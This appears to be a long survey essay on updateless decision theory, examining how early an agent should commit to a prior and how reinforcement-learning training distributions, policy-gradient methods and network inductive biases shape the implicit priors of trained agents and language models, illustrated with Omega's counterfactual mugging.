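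The causal agent rejects the rewrite. It believes it can't affect the researcher's prediction, and if the virus is coming anyway, it would rather lose $100 million than $150 million. If it is certain that the researcher expects it to pay, it would even spend $49 million to avoid the rewrite. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that a machine won't reliably correct a bad decision theory on its own, because it judges every possible correction by the theory it started with.

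### How far back to commit from

Updateless decision theory is meant to remove the dependence on when an agent happened to rewrite itself, because the agent goes back to its time 0 instead. Cole Wyeth (2025), in *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)*, reports talking to many updateless decision theorists over a week and finding no agreement on how early time 0 should be.

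In the strongest version, the agent commits from a prior that predates its own existence. The reason is that people, like the person who wanted flowers planted, may study an agent's code when they decide whether to build it. But an agent that doesn't exist yet has observed nothing, so it could use only what pure reason can establish. Any flaw in its prior would then affect its commitments for as long as it exists. Wyeth doubts that any prior would be safe to use this way without near-perfect knowledge of our universe.

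One could defend this ignorance by arguing that an ideal agent should do well in every mathematically possible world. Wyeth sees no direct reason to believe that those other worlds exist. Even if they do, an agent might be unable to reason about them in practice, and agents that care only about our universe would probably outcompete it here. People also formed their ideas about agency by observing the agents around them, so it isn't clear that they can say what the best agent would be from a position of total ignorance.

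A later date is safer because an agent that commits from the time of its creation, or shortly afterwards, could already know the basic facts about the universe and rule out most worlds like the lizards'. Wyeth asks why such an agent wouldn't make its commitments immediately. In its first moments, the agent can't think through every commitment it might need, so it has to work them out later and judge them by its earlier beliefs.

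That is a good reason for looking back, but it doesn't favour one date over another. Whether the agent that was studying Omega's marble pays would still depend on the year it chose. If the agent is updateless about mathematics too, the date also determines which mathematical mistakes it keeps. Wyeth objects that such an agent could follow a stupid strategy forever because it was once wrong about mathematics. Demski and colleagues accept a version of this worry. They describe the judgements of a logical inductor's initial state as basically arbitrary, because its early beliefs can be almost anything.

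Wyeth suggests son of EDT as a more conventional alternative. An evidential decision theorist would choose policies using everything it currently knows, including all the mathematics it has done so far, and commit itself when it saw a reason to. It should do well in prediction problems that it sees coming.

An agent that can rewrite itself freely may do so moments after its creation, when it knows almost nothing, and then keep the beliefs it had at that point forever. However, the agent might need a lot of mathematics to discover that it ought to rewrite itself, and it would be wiser by then. Wyeth also wonders whether someone could design a prior that makes nearly all commitments look bad until the agent is smart. Otherwise, Wyeth says, it is unsafe to let a new agent modify itself unless its makers can undo the changes and start again.

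These suggestions all delay the commitment, and as in policy selection, someone has to choose how long to wait. The agent can't find the right delay by trial and error. As Demski and colleagues point out, an agent can't learn whether a permanent change to itself was good, because it never sees all the consequences.

### Whether an updateless agent wants an updateless successor

Even if the date is settled and the agent is already updateless, it may not want every later version of itself to be updateless from the same prior. Finnveden's *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?* gives a reason to doubt that it would, starting with ordinary evidential decision theorists.

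Two agents that reason alike will probably choose alike, so an evidential decision theorist can treat its own choice as evidence of the other's. In one example, two such agents are each about to hand over to a successor. The successors will play a game in which each can pay $1 to send the other $10. Each parent can deploy either an updateless successor or a simple program that never pays. Nobody can observe or predict anybody else's choice.

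The two updateless successors would almost certainly make the same choice as each other, and each of them knows it. One parent believes that the other is equally likely to deploy either kind, and that its own choice is no evidence about the other's. An updateless successor will pay, because paying is worth half of $10 minus $1, or $4, and refusing is worth about nothing. But the parent sees these payoffs:

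| The parent deploys | The other successor is updateless (probability 1/2) | The other successor never pays (probability 1/2) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| An updateless successor | $9 | −$1 | $4 |
| A program that never pays | $10 | $0 | $5 |

The parent deploys the program that never pays. Its successor would have paid $1 because paying was evidence that the other successor would pay too. The parent's choice isn't evidence of that, so from the parent's point of view the dollar would be wasted. Finnveden suspects that, in general, an evidential decision theorist wants its successor to help the agents that the parent was correlated with and to ignore correlations that the successor acquires later. If the agents could see what the others had deployed, an updateless successor would do much better.

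In the comments under *A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness*, Finnveden extends the argument to parents that are updateless themselves. Even if an updateless agent and its later self have the same prior, they make different decisions, and under that prior the later decision may be correlated with facts that the earlier one isn't. The earlier agent won't want its later self to make sacrifices for the sake of those correlations.

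Demski replied that results about stable successors always depend on assumptions, so it matters when they hold. Ruling out Finnveden's case seems to require that deciding later to do something has the same correlations as rewriting yourself now so that you will do it. He called this a big assumption, but said he would expect to need it. In his view, binding itself earlier and deciding later differ only in the agent's mental steps, which a fair environment ignores.

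Demski and colleagues made an assumption of this kind in the theorems they published the following year. For the version of UDT that picks one act at a time, they assumed that forcing a later self to do something is worth exactly as much as having it do the same thing unforced. Finnveden's example violates this assumption. For the parent, a forced refusal is worth $5, but an unforced one is worth about nothing because it would be a sign that the other successor was refusing too.

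They also assume that the agent knows how good its next choice will be before it knows what the choice is, which they compare to knowing the value of your next chess move before you have found it. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* weakens this assumption by allowing a gap that disappears on average as the agent learns.

Finnveden agreed that Demski's assumption would defeat the counterexample but doubted that it was usually true. Suppose a human decides whether to program an AI to take an action, and a thousand years later the AI's superintelligent descendant, running on a computer the size of Jupiter, decides whether to take it. Finnveden would expect the human's decision to correlate mostly with those of other humans and other evolved species, and the superintelligence's with those of other superintelligences. Demski answered that he uses such theorems as sanity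 checks, and that UDT would still count as a success if it chose its successors reasonably when the assumptions failed.

Finnveden's objection is convincing for agents that change a great deal, which is the case that matters for self-improving machines. It means that a rewrite at time t fixes both the agent's prior and which other agents its successor will make sacrifices for. An agent that rewrites itself early may make that choice before it has met any of its eventual peers.

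### A designer with two candidate priors

Demski's essay considers how a designer should choose the prior, supposing that people already know exactly what humans value and how to build an updateless machine that pursues it. A very broad prior would bring back the trouble with the lizards, and a prior that includes too much knowledge would lead the machine to turn down bargains that people would have wanted it to accept. The critic in Demski's dialogue concludes that the machine should have exactly our own prior.

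However, nobody knows precisely what the right prior is. Suppose the designers have narrowed it down to two candidates, P1 and P2. They can't tell which is right, but the agent will be able to. They know that P2 is so bad that an agent that gave the two equal weight would cause a catastrophe by P1's standards. Even the critic agrees that this agent should find out which prior is right and then use only that one. It should therefore be updateful about this question, though it can remain updateless about everything else.

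Omega's coin shows how giving two priors equal weight can go wrong. Suppose P1 gives heads a probability of 99% and P2 gives it 50%. A policy of paying $100 on heads, which earns $1,000 on tails, has an expected value of −$89 under P1 and $450 under P2. The average is $180.50, so an agent that weights the priors equally will pay. If P1 is the right prior, that is a bad policy, and it could be disastrous if lives were at stake instead of dollars.

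One commenter thought that an ordinary, fully updateless machine could handle such cases. Suppose that one envelope contains $100, opening the other costs $10,000, and a long calculation reveals which is which. The best policy to choose at the outset is to do the calculation and open the envelope with the $100, or to open neither if there isn't time.

Whether this works for P1 and P2 depends on what the machine thinks it is learning. It might believe that people endorse whichever prior describes the coin better, so that finding out which one they endorse is evidence about the coin. Or it might treat the two as unrelated. If each finding is equally likely, and Omega holds the finding fixed when it predicts the machine, the policies compare as follows:

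| Policy | The finding is evidence about the coin | The finding is unrelated to the coin |
|---|---|---|
| Always pay if asked | $180.50 | $180.50 |
| Pay only if people endorse P2 | $225 | $90.25 |
| Never pay | $0 | $0 |

If the finding is evidence about the coin, the commenter is right, and the updateless machine learns as the designers hoped. If the finding is unrelated to the coin, the machine keeps paying even after it discovers that people endorse P1, because P2 still counts for half of its original calculation, and paying is a good idea under P2 whatever people endorse.

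Demski replied roughly that some hypotheses, which he calls nosy neighbours, assign value to what the agent does even in situations where they are false, and that a broad prior is hard to clear of them. Lizard World is one such hypothesis. In another of his examples, a machine doesn't know whether people value puppies or rainbows, and rainbows are slightly easier to make. If each hypothesis assigns value only to what happens in the world where it is true, the machine finds out what people want and makes that. If the puppy hypothesis also assigns value to puppies in the rainbow world, and vice versa, the machine makes rainbows in both worlds, whatever it finds out.

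Without some exception to updatelessness, then, the designers can't rely on the machine to adopt the right prior. Demski extends the argument to people. We don't know exactly what our own prior is either, so we shouldn't yet commit to acting on our best guess at it. He first describes this as uncertainty about what we believe, but then says it is closer to uncertainty about which beliefs we endorse. A psychologist could in principle find out what people believe by studying them, but that may not settle what they ought to endorse. A machine that learned only what people believe might faithfully adopt a prior that they would reject on reflection.

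Open-minded updatelessness already allowed this kind of revision. One of its originators commented that the idea was always to let an agent revise its prior when it had become aware of a new possibility or had thought harder about the principles for choosing priors. Alice's trouble with the unyielding driver was an example of the first case, and the designers' machine is an example of the second.

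### Whether someone could exploit the update

Soto objected that this update is no safer than any other. Which beliefs a person endorses is another fact about the world, and someone could reward or punish an agent for updating on it.

For example, suppose Omega replaces the coin with the designers' question of whether people endorse P1 or P2. If the answer turns out to be P1, Omega asks the machine for $100. If it is P2, Omega pays $1,000, provided the machine would have paid in the other case. The designers consider the two answers equally likely, so being willing to pay has an expected value of $450. But when their machine learns that P1 is right, it updates as instructed and refuses to pay. The exception meant to protect the designers therefore loses them that expected $450.

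Demski was comfortable assuming that nobody sets such traps, to get clean results, as long as the resulting theory also behaves fairly sensibly when somebody does. Soto also argued that the choice of a prior will always be arbitrary in an important sense, because we can't know the right one in advance and have to extrapolate from what we happen to have observed. He prefers research on particulars, which would include finding out which ways of extracting information from people are robust and safe. The designers' machine would need that research anyway, since it has to find out which prior people endorse.

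Soto's objection shows that the exception has a drawback, but the designers would probably still want it. Without it, they risk a catastrophe whenever P1 and P2 disagree enough. The exception loses them only the bargains that depend on which prior people endorse, and those seem much rarer. But the designers judge how rare they are from their present beliefs, so they are relying on a prior to decide when the machine may change its prior.

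### Whether a prior can be correct

The designers assume that one of their candidate priors is right. Subjective Bayesians would accept either one if it is coherent, and the critic in Demski's dialogue says that an agent has no choice but to trust its own prior.

A well-known result supports the critic. Suppose a woman is 70% sure it will rain, and we penalize a forecast by the square of its distance from the truth, counting rain as 1 and no rain as 0. By her own probabilities, a forecast of 70% has an expected penalty of 0.21, while forecasts of 50% and 90% both have an expected penalty of 0.25. Any forecast other than 70% has a higher expected penalty by her probabilities. Carr (2019) explains in *A modesty proposal* that philosophers usually require any measure of accuracy to have this property, which they call strict propriety. By that standard, an agent will recommend whichever prior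 it starts from, whether P1 or P2.

Demski replies that this applies only to alternatives the agent can write out in full. The woman can reasonably prefer "whatever the weather service thinks" to her own 70%, because she doesn't know what it thinks but expects it to be better informed. Carr calls such options credal gambles, which are plans where the beliefs you end up with depend on how the world turns out. The plan to adopt whichever prior people endorse looks similar.

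The critic answers that ordinary updating already covers this. If the woman trusts the weather service, she will update on its forecast when she hears it, without changing her prior. Demski suspects that a limited agent can't always do this, because planning for every set of beliefs it might later trust would require fitting them all inside its present ones. Switching to the new beliefs may take far fewer resources. He is wary of resting his case on this argument, since it would leave UDT as the ideal that limited agents only approximate.

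The comparison has another difficulty. The woman defers to the weather service because she expects its forecasts to be closer to the truth. An agent that starts from P2 and sees no connection between the coin and what people endorse has no such reason to defer to people who endorse P1. If it should defer anyway, P1 must be the better prior for some reason other than expected accuracy.

### Objective priors and doubts about them

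Objective Bayesians look for that standard in rules that everybody should follow. Many of them think of a person's beliefs as built on an ur-prior, which Carr describes metaphorically as the credences she assigns before receiving any evidence. Carr's example is a rule that Pettigrew defended in 2016, which is to choose the ur-prior with the best worst-case accuracy. With no evidence about rain, a forecast of 50% has a penalty of 0.25 whatever happens, while a forecast of 70% has a penalty of 0.49 if it stays dry. The rule therefore spreads probability evenly over the most specific possibilities, as the principle of indifference does.

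Indifference gives a definite answer once someone has decided how to divide up the possibilities, which was already a problem with Alice's types of driver. But that answer may be a bad one for an updateless agent, which would then commit from the ignorance that worried Wyeth. And if the designers apply indifference to their own question, they get even odds between P1 and P2, which is what they wanted the machine to avoid.

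Carr mainly asks whether a rational person can be unsure which ur-priors are rational. The designers clearly are unsure, and doubts of this general kind often seem reasonable. In one of Carr's examples, Jane is 50% confident in a hypothesis when a reliable friend tells her that somebody has almost certainly drugged her tea. The drug makes people's confidence too high or too low for their evidence, and nobody can feel it working. Jane hasn't actually taken it, and her 50% confidence is perfectly rational, but she should still doubt that her confidence is rational.

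Carr examines accuracy-first epistemology, which derives every rule of rational belief from the pursuit of accuracy. This view leaves no room for doubt about which ur-priors are rational. If some rule picks out the rational ones, an ideally rational thinker knows the rule and everything that follows from it, so she knows which ur-priors it permits. Carr thinks such theories may be unable to accommodate this kind of doubt, and that this may ultimately count against them.

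A defender of accuracy-first epistemology could say that real designers aren't ideal thinkers and haven't yet worked out which prior is right. Whether P1 is the right prior would then be a question that thought alone could settle, like the parity of a distant digit of pi. A machine that learned the answer would be updating on a calculation, and Soto's trap would be a counterlogical mugging. Demski's exception then looks like a narrower version of the proposal to update on all calculations, because the machine would accept its philosophical conclusions but could still ignore what it learned about the digits of pi.

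Philosophers also disagree about what to do with such doubts. Level-bridgers, as Carr calls them, think that doubt about whether your beliefs are rational can affect what you should believe. Level-splitters accept that the doubt is reasonable but think it shouldn't affect your other beliefs. Demski's argument needs something like the bridgers' view, because a level-splitter could doubt that P2 was rational and still act from it. But doubt alone doesn't give a new prior. Jane has no more reason to think her confidence too low than too high, so she stays at 50% even if she is a bridger.

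If Dai is right that philosophers still have to work out what priors should contain, it would be too early to build a permanent prior into a machine. But a machine that waits for the answer will learn other things in the meantime, including facts that an updateless agent might have preferred to ignore. It would have to keep those facts out of its choice of policy, even though it might need some of them to work out what priors should contain.

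Demski calls his own standard "subjectively objective" and compares it to a view of morality that Eliezer Yudkowsky set out in a series of essays. Roughly, the standard for a good prior comes from us, but we can still be wrong about what it requires. He thinks decision theorists already rely on something similar when they call Omega's coin fair, even though a strict subjectivist would say that no coin is really fair, since it lands one way or the other and the even odds exist only in somebody's mind. Anyone who asks which prior to use with UDT is asking for a standard beyond accuracy, because the most accurate belief about a coin that has landed heads is that it landed heads.

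He partly explains what "fair" means here. A toss is fair if it fits naturally into a series of tosses that comes out heads about half the time and has no other pattern he could exploit with his limited intelligence. By this standard, even odds are still appropriate for the coin after it has landed. They are also appropriate for a very distant digit of pi, but not for the third digit.

The account works well for coins, but what counts as random depends on how well the observer can find patterns. The 10,000th digit isn't random to a machine that can calculate it at once, so the machine would have to decide how capable an observer to judge by. The account also requires a series of similar cases. Omega's coin belongs to an obvious series, but a first encounter with an unfamiliar kind of agent could belong to many, each with its own frequency, or to none.

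## An agent trained by reward: the training distribution as a prior

In reinforcement learning, an agent is trained on a long series of cases, called episodes. It tries out actions in each episode and gets a numerical reward, and a training algorithm adjusts it so that high rewards become more common. Whoever sets up the training decides which episodes the agent practises on and how often each kind comes up. Since nobody writes a prior into the agent directly, those frequencies are the leading candidate for its prior at time 0.

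They are a candidate because training and updateless choice maximise sums of the same form. McAllister's rule adds up the prior probability of each history times its utility. Training looks for the policy with the highest value of

J(policy) = Σ P(θ) × R(policy, θ),

where θ is a kind of task, P(θ) is its share of the training episodes, and R is the average reward the policy earns on it. If P(θ) is the prior and reward is utility, this is the policy an updateless agent would choose. A policy can do badly in one kind of episode and still come out on top if that makes it do better in another, as paying Omega does.

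### How a network comes to act like a Bayesian

Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, worked out what this means for agents with memory that are trained by meta-learning, in which a neural network practises on many tasks so that it can learn a new one quickly. At the start of each episode, the training program clears the network's memory and draws a task from P(θ) without revealing which. The network then predicts or acts for a number of steps, and the program adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. After training the weights stay fixed, so the network can store what it learns about a new task only in its memory.

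Suppose each task is a coin with its own bias, every bias is equally likely, and the network has to predict each toss without being told which coin it has. Its best estimate of the probability of heads is how often heads came next in the training episodes that began with the same tosses. After two heads and a tail this is 3/5, and after h heads in n tosses it is (h + 1)/(n + 2), which is what a Bayesian with an even prior over the biases would calculate. The training program never applies Bayes' rule, but the predictions match it because coins that favour heads are more common among the episodes that begin with two heads.

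A different mix of training coins gives a different prior. If 99% of the training coins were fair and 1% landed heads four times in five, the best prediction after the same three tosses would be a 50.3% chance of heads.

*Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) tested the theory on ten prediction tasks and four bandit tasks whose ideal Bayesian behaviour can be calculated. (A bandit task is a choice between slot machines with unknown payout rates.) The trained networks behaved almost identically to the ideal agents, and training runs from different starting weights produced similar results. The networks' internal states matched those of the ideal agents less closely, and seemed to keep details that a Bayesian can discard, such as the order in which heads and tails came up.

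These results depend on the network being able to represent the best policy and on training finding it, and neither is safe to assume in harder tasks. In *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation*, Kuo, Dabney and colleagues (2025) gave agents a bandit with eleven arms. One of the first ten arms pays 5 and the other nine pay 1, while the eleventh pays at most 1 but reveals which arm pays 5. A standard agent learned to try the eleventh arm first but didn't consistently use that information. An agent with an added module for predicting its next observations and rewards learned the best policy.

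Chen, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?*, looked for signs of a prior more directly. They trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, to choose arms from a record of earlier pulls, and checked two things that must hold for any agent that chooses by Bayesian beliefs:

- In the simpler bandits, only the number of pulls and the total reward of each arm should matter. Sorting the record, or changing single rewards while keeping the totals, should make no difference.
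- The agent shouldn't be able to predict which way it will change its mind. If it imagines future results using its own predictions, its later probability of choosing an arm should on average equal its present one.

The transformers failed the first check in every setting and the second in nearly all of them, including cases where they earned about as much as a standard Bayesian method. Each test used 5,000 samples, enough to detect even small discrepancies, so the failures don't show how far the transformers' behaviour is from that of the nearest real prior.

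An agent that is nearly Bayesian is good enough for most purposes, but it may not be when Omega asks for money, because an agent that assigns heads a probability of 90% pays and one that assigns it 92% refuses. If an irrelevant detail, such as the order of past results, can change whether a trained agent pays, no single prior describes what it does.

These experiments are evidence about a trained agent's prior, but they can't show whether the agent is updateless. In a bandit task, as in an ordinary bet, what the agent does in one episode has no effect on its reward in another, so an updateful agent and an updateless one behave identically. Testing for updatelessness would require including something like Omega in the training.

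### Training an agent to pay Omega

A simulated environment can work out what an agent would have done in a history that never happened. *Extending Environments To Measure Self-Reflection In Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes environments that do this using a stored copy of the agent.

As an illustration, suppose designers build counterfactual mugging this way. The coin lands heads in a fraction q of the training episodes. After heads, Omega asks for $100, and the agent pays with probability π (a label here, not the number). After tails, Omega runs the copy as though the coin had landed heads and gives the agent $1,000 if the copy pays. The average reward per episode is

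J(π) = π[1000(1 − q) − 100q],

which is 450π when q is one half.

One way to train the agent is to score whole policies. The algorithm tries a value of π over many episodes, records the average reward and moves towards values that did better. Since π = 0.4 earns $180 per episode and π = 0.6 earns $270, it keeps raising π until the agent always pays.

Most reinforcement learning doesn't work like this. A standard policy-gradient method looks at the actions the agent took within an episode and makes them more likely if the reward was high and less likely if it was low. After heads, paying brings −$100 and refusing brings nothing, so paying becomes less likely. After tails, the agent may receive $1,000, but it took no action in that episode, so the method has nothing to make more likely. At even odds, the effect of raising π breaks down as follows:

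| | From heads episodes | From tails episodes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True effect on average reward | −50 | +500 | +450 |
| Effect that a standard policy gradient counts | −50 | 0 | −50 |

The agent therefore learns to refuse at any q above zero. If the designers counted the copy's choice as one of the agent's own actions, the same method would credit that choice with the $1,000 and the agent would learn to pay. The episodes, the rewards and the value of q are the same in both cases, so even when the training distribution supplies the odds, the training algorithm determines whether the agent acts on them as an updateless agent would.

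### Learners that judge one action at a time

In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues proved a result of this kind for value-based learners, which estimate the reward from each action in each situation and choose the action with the highest estimate. In the environments they study, rewards can depend on the agent's whole policy as well as on its action. They leave policy-gradient methods for later work.

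Their main example is Newcomb's problem, the predictor's game with the box and the smaller prize. In their version, the smaller prize is 5, and the box contains 10 with probability x, where x is the agent's own probability of taking only the box. For any fixed x, taking both prizes earns 5 more than taking only the box. But the average reward is 5 + 5x, which is highest when the agent always takes only the box.

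Bell and colleagues show that a value-based learner can't settle on that policy if it keeps trying every action and its estimates become accurate. It can settle only on a policy they call ratifiable, in which each action is the best available to an agent with that policy. Here that means taking both prizes. In the mugging it means refusing to pay, because once the coin has landed heads, keeping the $100 is better whatever the agent's policy is.

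A learner that stops exploring too early can get stuck on taking one box, but only because it never learned what the alternative was worth. In another problem, Death in Damascus, Death goes to whichever city he predicts you will choose, and the only ratifiable policy is to choose between the two cities with equal probability. A learner that nearly always takes its top-rated action can't randomize this way, so it never converges on a policy. What it does afterward depends partly on when its developers happened to end training.

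Research on performative reinforcement learning, where the environment changes in response to the agent's policy, has found the same gap. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2022) distinguishes a policy that is optimal when the environment's response is taken into account from one that is merely stable, meaning that it is best for the environment it has produced. The usual method is repeated retraining, which finds the best policy for a fixed environment, deploys it, lets the environment respond, and then repeats the process. Suppose an agent that always pays Omega is retrained this way, with even odds in Omega's game. With the $1,000 rewards held fixed, refusing appears to raise the agent's average from $450 to $500. Once the agent starts refusing, the rewards stop and its average falls to zero. Refusing is still the best response to an Omega who gives nothing, so the agent continues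 to refuse.

Chen and Huang (2025), in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, propose a method that changes the policy slightly, measures the whole effect, including the environment's response, and moves the policy in the better direction. They prove that it reaches the optimal policy if the environment's response is weak enough compared with a bonus for varied behaviour. The method in effect scores whole policies, and it would teach an agent to pay.

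Bell and colleagues think such situations are common wherever people know how a machine behaves. Self-driving cars are careful, and human drivers have learned to cut them off. An experiment in which a car chose at random each day between careful and aggressive driving wouldn't reveal this, because the other drivers wouldn't know which it had chosen.

This is close to Alice's game of Chicken. If 5% of the drivers in her training were crazy, training that scores whole policies would teach her to always dare. A learner that scores single actions would, like the updateful Alice, learn to swerve at every dare and be exploited by normal drivers. The more common training methods would therefore tend to produce an agent that gives way.

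Developers may select for whole policies without intending to. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, studied systems that can raise their scores by changing their own future inputs, as a recommendation system might by changing its users' tastes. They found that adding meta-learning to training could bring out this behaviour. Similarly, developers who train many agents with a standard method and keep the highest earners are choosing between whole policies, which favours any agent that happens to pay Omega.

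Rewards can also come from a person who judges what the agent did. Oesterheld (2019) shows that the behaviour of an agent that seeks an overseer's approval can depend on the overseer's decision theory as well as its own. After the coin lands heads, an overseer who judges paying as if the coin had not yet been tossed, at even odds, would score it as +$450. An overseer who judges by the result would score it as −$100. A standard learner would learn to pay under the first overseer and to refuse under the second. If it learned to pay, the prior behind the payment would be the overseer's, whatever fraction of the training coins had landed heads.

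### When the odds change after training

Suppose the designers scored whole policies at even odds during training, and the resulting agent always pays. They then deploy it where the coin lands heads 95% of the time. The agent now loses an average of $45 per encounter, although always paying is still the right policy under the odds it was trained on.

The designers could have prevented this by varying the coin. Suppose the coin lands heads 5% of the time in half the training worlds and 95% of the time in the other half, and the agent sees a long record of earlier tosses before Omega asks it to pay. Heads still comes up in half of all episodes, and always paying still earns $450 on average. But if Omega holds the record fixed when he makes his prediction, paying only when the record shows a low rate of heads earns $945 in half the worlds and nothing in the others, or $472.50 on average. An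 agent trained this way would refuse to pay in the 95% world, without any change to its rule.

A description of the agent's prior has to include how the odds of heads vary between worlds and what evidence goes with those odds, as well as the overall frequency of heads. If every training coin was fair, the agent never had a reason to look at the record.

It is then hard to predict what the agent will do with an unfamiliar coin. The theoretical guarantees cover only tasks that the training included. *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (2025) proves that an ideal learner's beliefs concentrate on the true task, but only if the training distribution gave that task a positive probability. A task with zero probability is like the crazy driver that Alice had never thought of.

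Trained agents sometimes do better than this. *Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an agent that kept improving on a bandit whose best arms were the opposite of those in its training. The agent had evidently learned something more general than a list of training tasks, which helps its performance but makes the training distribution a less accurate description of its prior.

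### Training in several stages

Many systems go through more than one kind of training, each with its own distribution. Suppose an agent trains on 900,000 episodes with a fair coin and then 100,000 with a coin that lands heads 95% of the time. Across all the episodes, heads comes up 54.5% of the time and always paying earns about $400 per episode on average, so an agent with the pooled distribution as its prior should pay. But in the second stage paying loses an average of $45 per episode, so an algorithm that scores whole policies will teach the agent to refuse if that stage lasts long enough. If the stage ends early, the agent may still be paying. If the second stage contains no muggings at all, the agent may keep its habit of paying, or the habit may change as a side effect of learning something else.

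Developers often penalize the agent for moving too far from the model that the earlier stage produced. Under the usual penalty, the best policy's probability for each action is the earlier model's probability times e^(reward/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1, where β is the strength of the penalty. This has the same form as Bayes' rule, with the earlier model as the prior. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) gives a single Bayesian account of several kinds of training.

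Suppose the earlier model pays Omega 90% of the time, and the later stage scores paying as −100 and refusing as 0. The new model then pays about 77% of the time if β is 100, and about 6% of the time if β is 20. Developers choose β to keep training stable and the model useful, and are probably not thinking about Omega. The earlier model acts as a prior in the formula, but it isn't the kind an updateless agent needs, because the 90% is a probability of paying rather than of heads.

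### What the network itself prefers

Rewards constrain what an agent does in its training episodes. Outside those episodes, as Ortega and colleagues note, its behaviour depends on how the network generalises. Networks have inductive biases. The best known is simplicity bias, which *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) defines as a tendency to favour simpler hypotheses even when more complex ones fit the data equally well.

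*Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) reviews evidence that common network designs and training procedures make simple functions far more likely than complex ones, and that this bias is already present in networks with random weights, before any training. *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) recounts an experiment in which networks could classify data by either of two features. One feature separated the classes with a single straight cut, and the other required dividing the data into three bands. The networks relied on the first feature, even when it separated the classes by a smaller margin.

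Suppose every training episode had a fair coin and the usual stakes. "Pay whenever Omega asks" then earns exactly as much as "pay when the stated odds and stakes make it worthwhile", so the reward doesn't favour either policy. The first is simpler, and a network with a simplicity bias may well learn it. If Omega later announces that the coin lands heads 95% of the time, an agent following the first policy pays and one following the second refuses. The first agent might also pay an impostor who never rewards anybody.

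Some researchers treat simplicity bias as a prior. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) discusses Bayesian accounts on which this bias explains why networks generalise well, because it picks out the simpler of the many functions that fit the training data. But an updateless agent needs a prior over worlds, and this is a prior over the functions a network might compute, which for an agent are policies. A policy can be simple without being the best one under any prior over worlds. For example, no prior probability of heads would make paying at every announced odds the best policy for an agent that believed the announcements.

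### Whether an agent that pays is updateless

An agent that has learned to pay Omega only at sensible odds may still not be updateless. In the training described above, Omega predicts by running a copy of the agent, and the copy also observes heads. An agent that observes heads may therefore be the real one or the copy. At even odds, half of all such observations belong to copies, whose payment brings in $1,000. An updateful agent that knows this, and cares about the reward whether it is real or a copy, calculates that paying is worth 0.5 × $1,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $450, so it pays. For any other q, the proportion of copies is 1 − q, so its calculation still matches the updateless agent's. Rewards in this environment therefore can't select for one way of reasoning over the other.

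The two agents would act differently if they met an Omega who predicts by studying an agent's code without running it. The updateful agent would then be sure it was the real one and refuse to pay, while the updateless agent would still pay. A third agent might pay in both cases out of habit, without calculating anything.

The formula for J assumes a risk-neutral agent, but training doesn't have to produce one. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) starts from the finding that standard meta-training produces agents that care only about average reward and treat unknown odds like known ones. It then changes the training procedure to produce agents that are sensitive to risk and to not knowing the odds. Such an agent might turn Omega down at even odds because it dislikes the gamble, and someone who knew only its choice could wrongly infer that its prior made heads very likely.

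Even if an agent is risk-neutral, a single choice is weak evidence about its prior. Agents trained at q = 0.5 and q = 0.8 would both learn to pay when the reward is $1,000, because both values of q are below the threshold of 10/11. Lower rewards would distinguish them, because the first agent should stop paying when the reward falls below $100 and the second when it falls below $400. But this works only if their training included a range of rewards. If the reward was always $1,000, their choices at $200 would depend on how each network generalises, and both might still pay.

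## A language model: experiments that look for a prior

A large language model first learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in an enormous collection of documents. Its developers then train it further, partly by reward, to be a useful assistant. If training data supply a prior, most of a language model's prior should come from the documents it first learned from. Nobody can list the hypotheses about the world that so much text contains, or say how much weight each one gets, so researchers have looked for a prior in how the models behave.

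An updateless agent would need a single prior, because it has to weigh both results of Omega's toss by the same beliefs. So it matters whether a model behaves as if it had one prior, as well as what that prior is.

### Learning from the examples in a prompt

Give a language model three English words with their French translations, then a fourth English word alone, and it will usually supply the French. Its weights don't change, and nobody has told it that the task is translation. Researchers call this in-context learning. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, proposed that the model infers a hidden concept that the examples share, much as a Bayesian infers which coin produced a run of tosses. A survey, *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), credits them with being the first to interpret it this way. In symbols,

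P(next item | prompt) = Σ P(next item | c) × P(c | prompt),

where the sum runs over the concepts c that might lie behind the prompt. The prior is the set of weights P(c) from before any examples. Suppose a list begins 2, 4, and the only concepts are "even numbers", with a prior weight of 75%, and "powers of two", with 25%. Both fit the list equally well so far, so the model should give 6 a probability of 75% and 8 a probability of 25%.

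Xie and colleagues trained networks on a small artificial collection of documents, and the networks learned from examples in a prompt. Their performance also depended on the order of the examples, which would not matter to a Bayesian who treats them as independent draws. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) continues to develop the idea for large models in practical use.

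### A test that covers every prior at once

A Bayesian can't expect to change her mind in a particular direction, which was the basis of the second check on the bandit-playing transformers. Take the coin-predicting network that gives heads a 3/5 chance after two heads and a tail. If the next toss is heads, its forecast rises to 4/6, and if it is tails, the forecast falls to 3/6. Weighted by the network's own probabilities, the average is

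3/5 × 4/6 + 2/5 × 3/6 = 3/5,

which is its present forecast. Statisticians call this the martingale property. It should hold however many future tosses the network generates for itself before making its forecast.

Every system that learns by updating a prior has this property when the order of the data carries no information. A clear failure is therefore evidence against every prior, so a tester doesn't need to guess which one a model might have.

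*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) uses a drug trial to explain what a failure would mean. A company has results for 50 of its 100 patients and has a language model generate results for the other 50. The generated results contain no new information about the drug, so they should not change the model's forecast on average. If they do, Falck and colleagues call the change an introspective hallucination.

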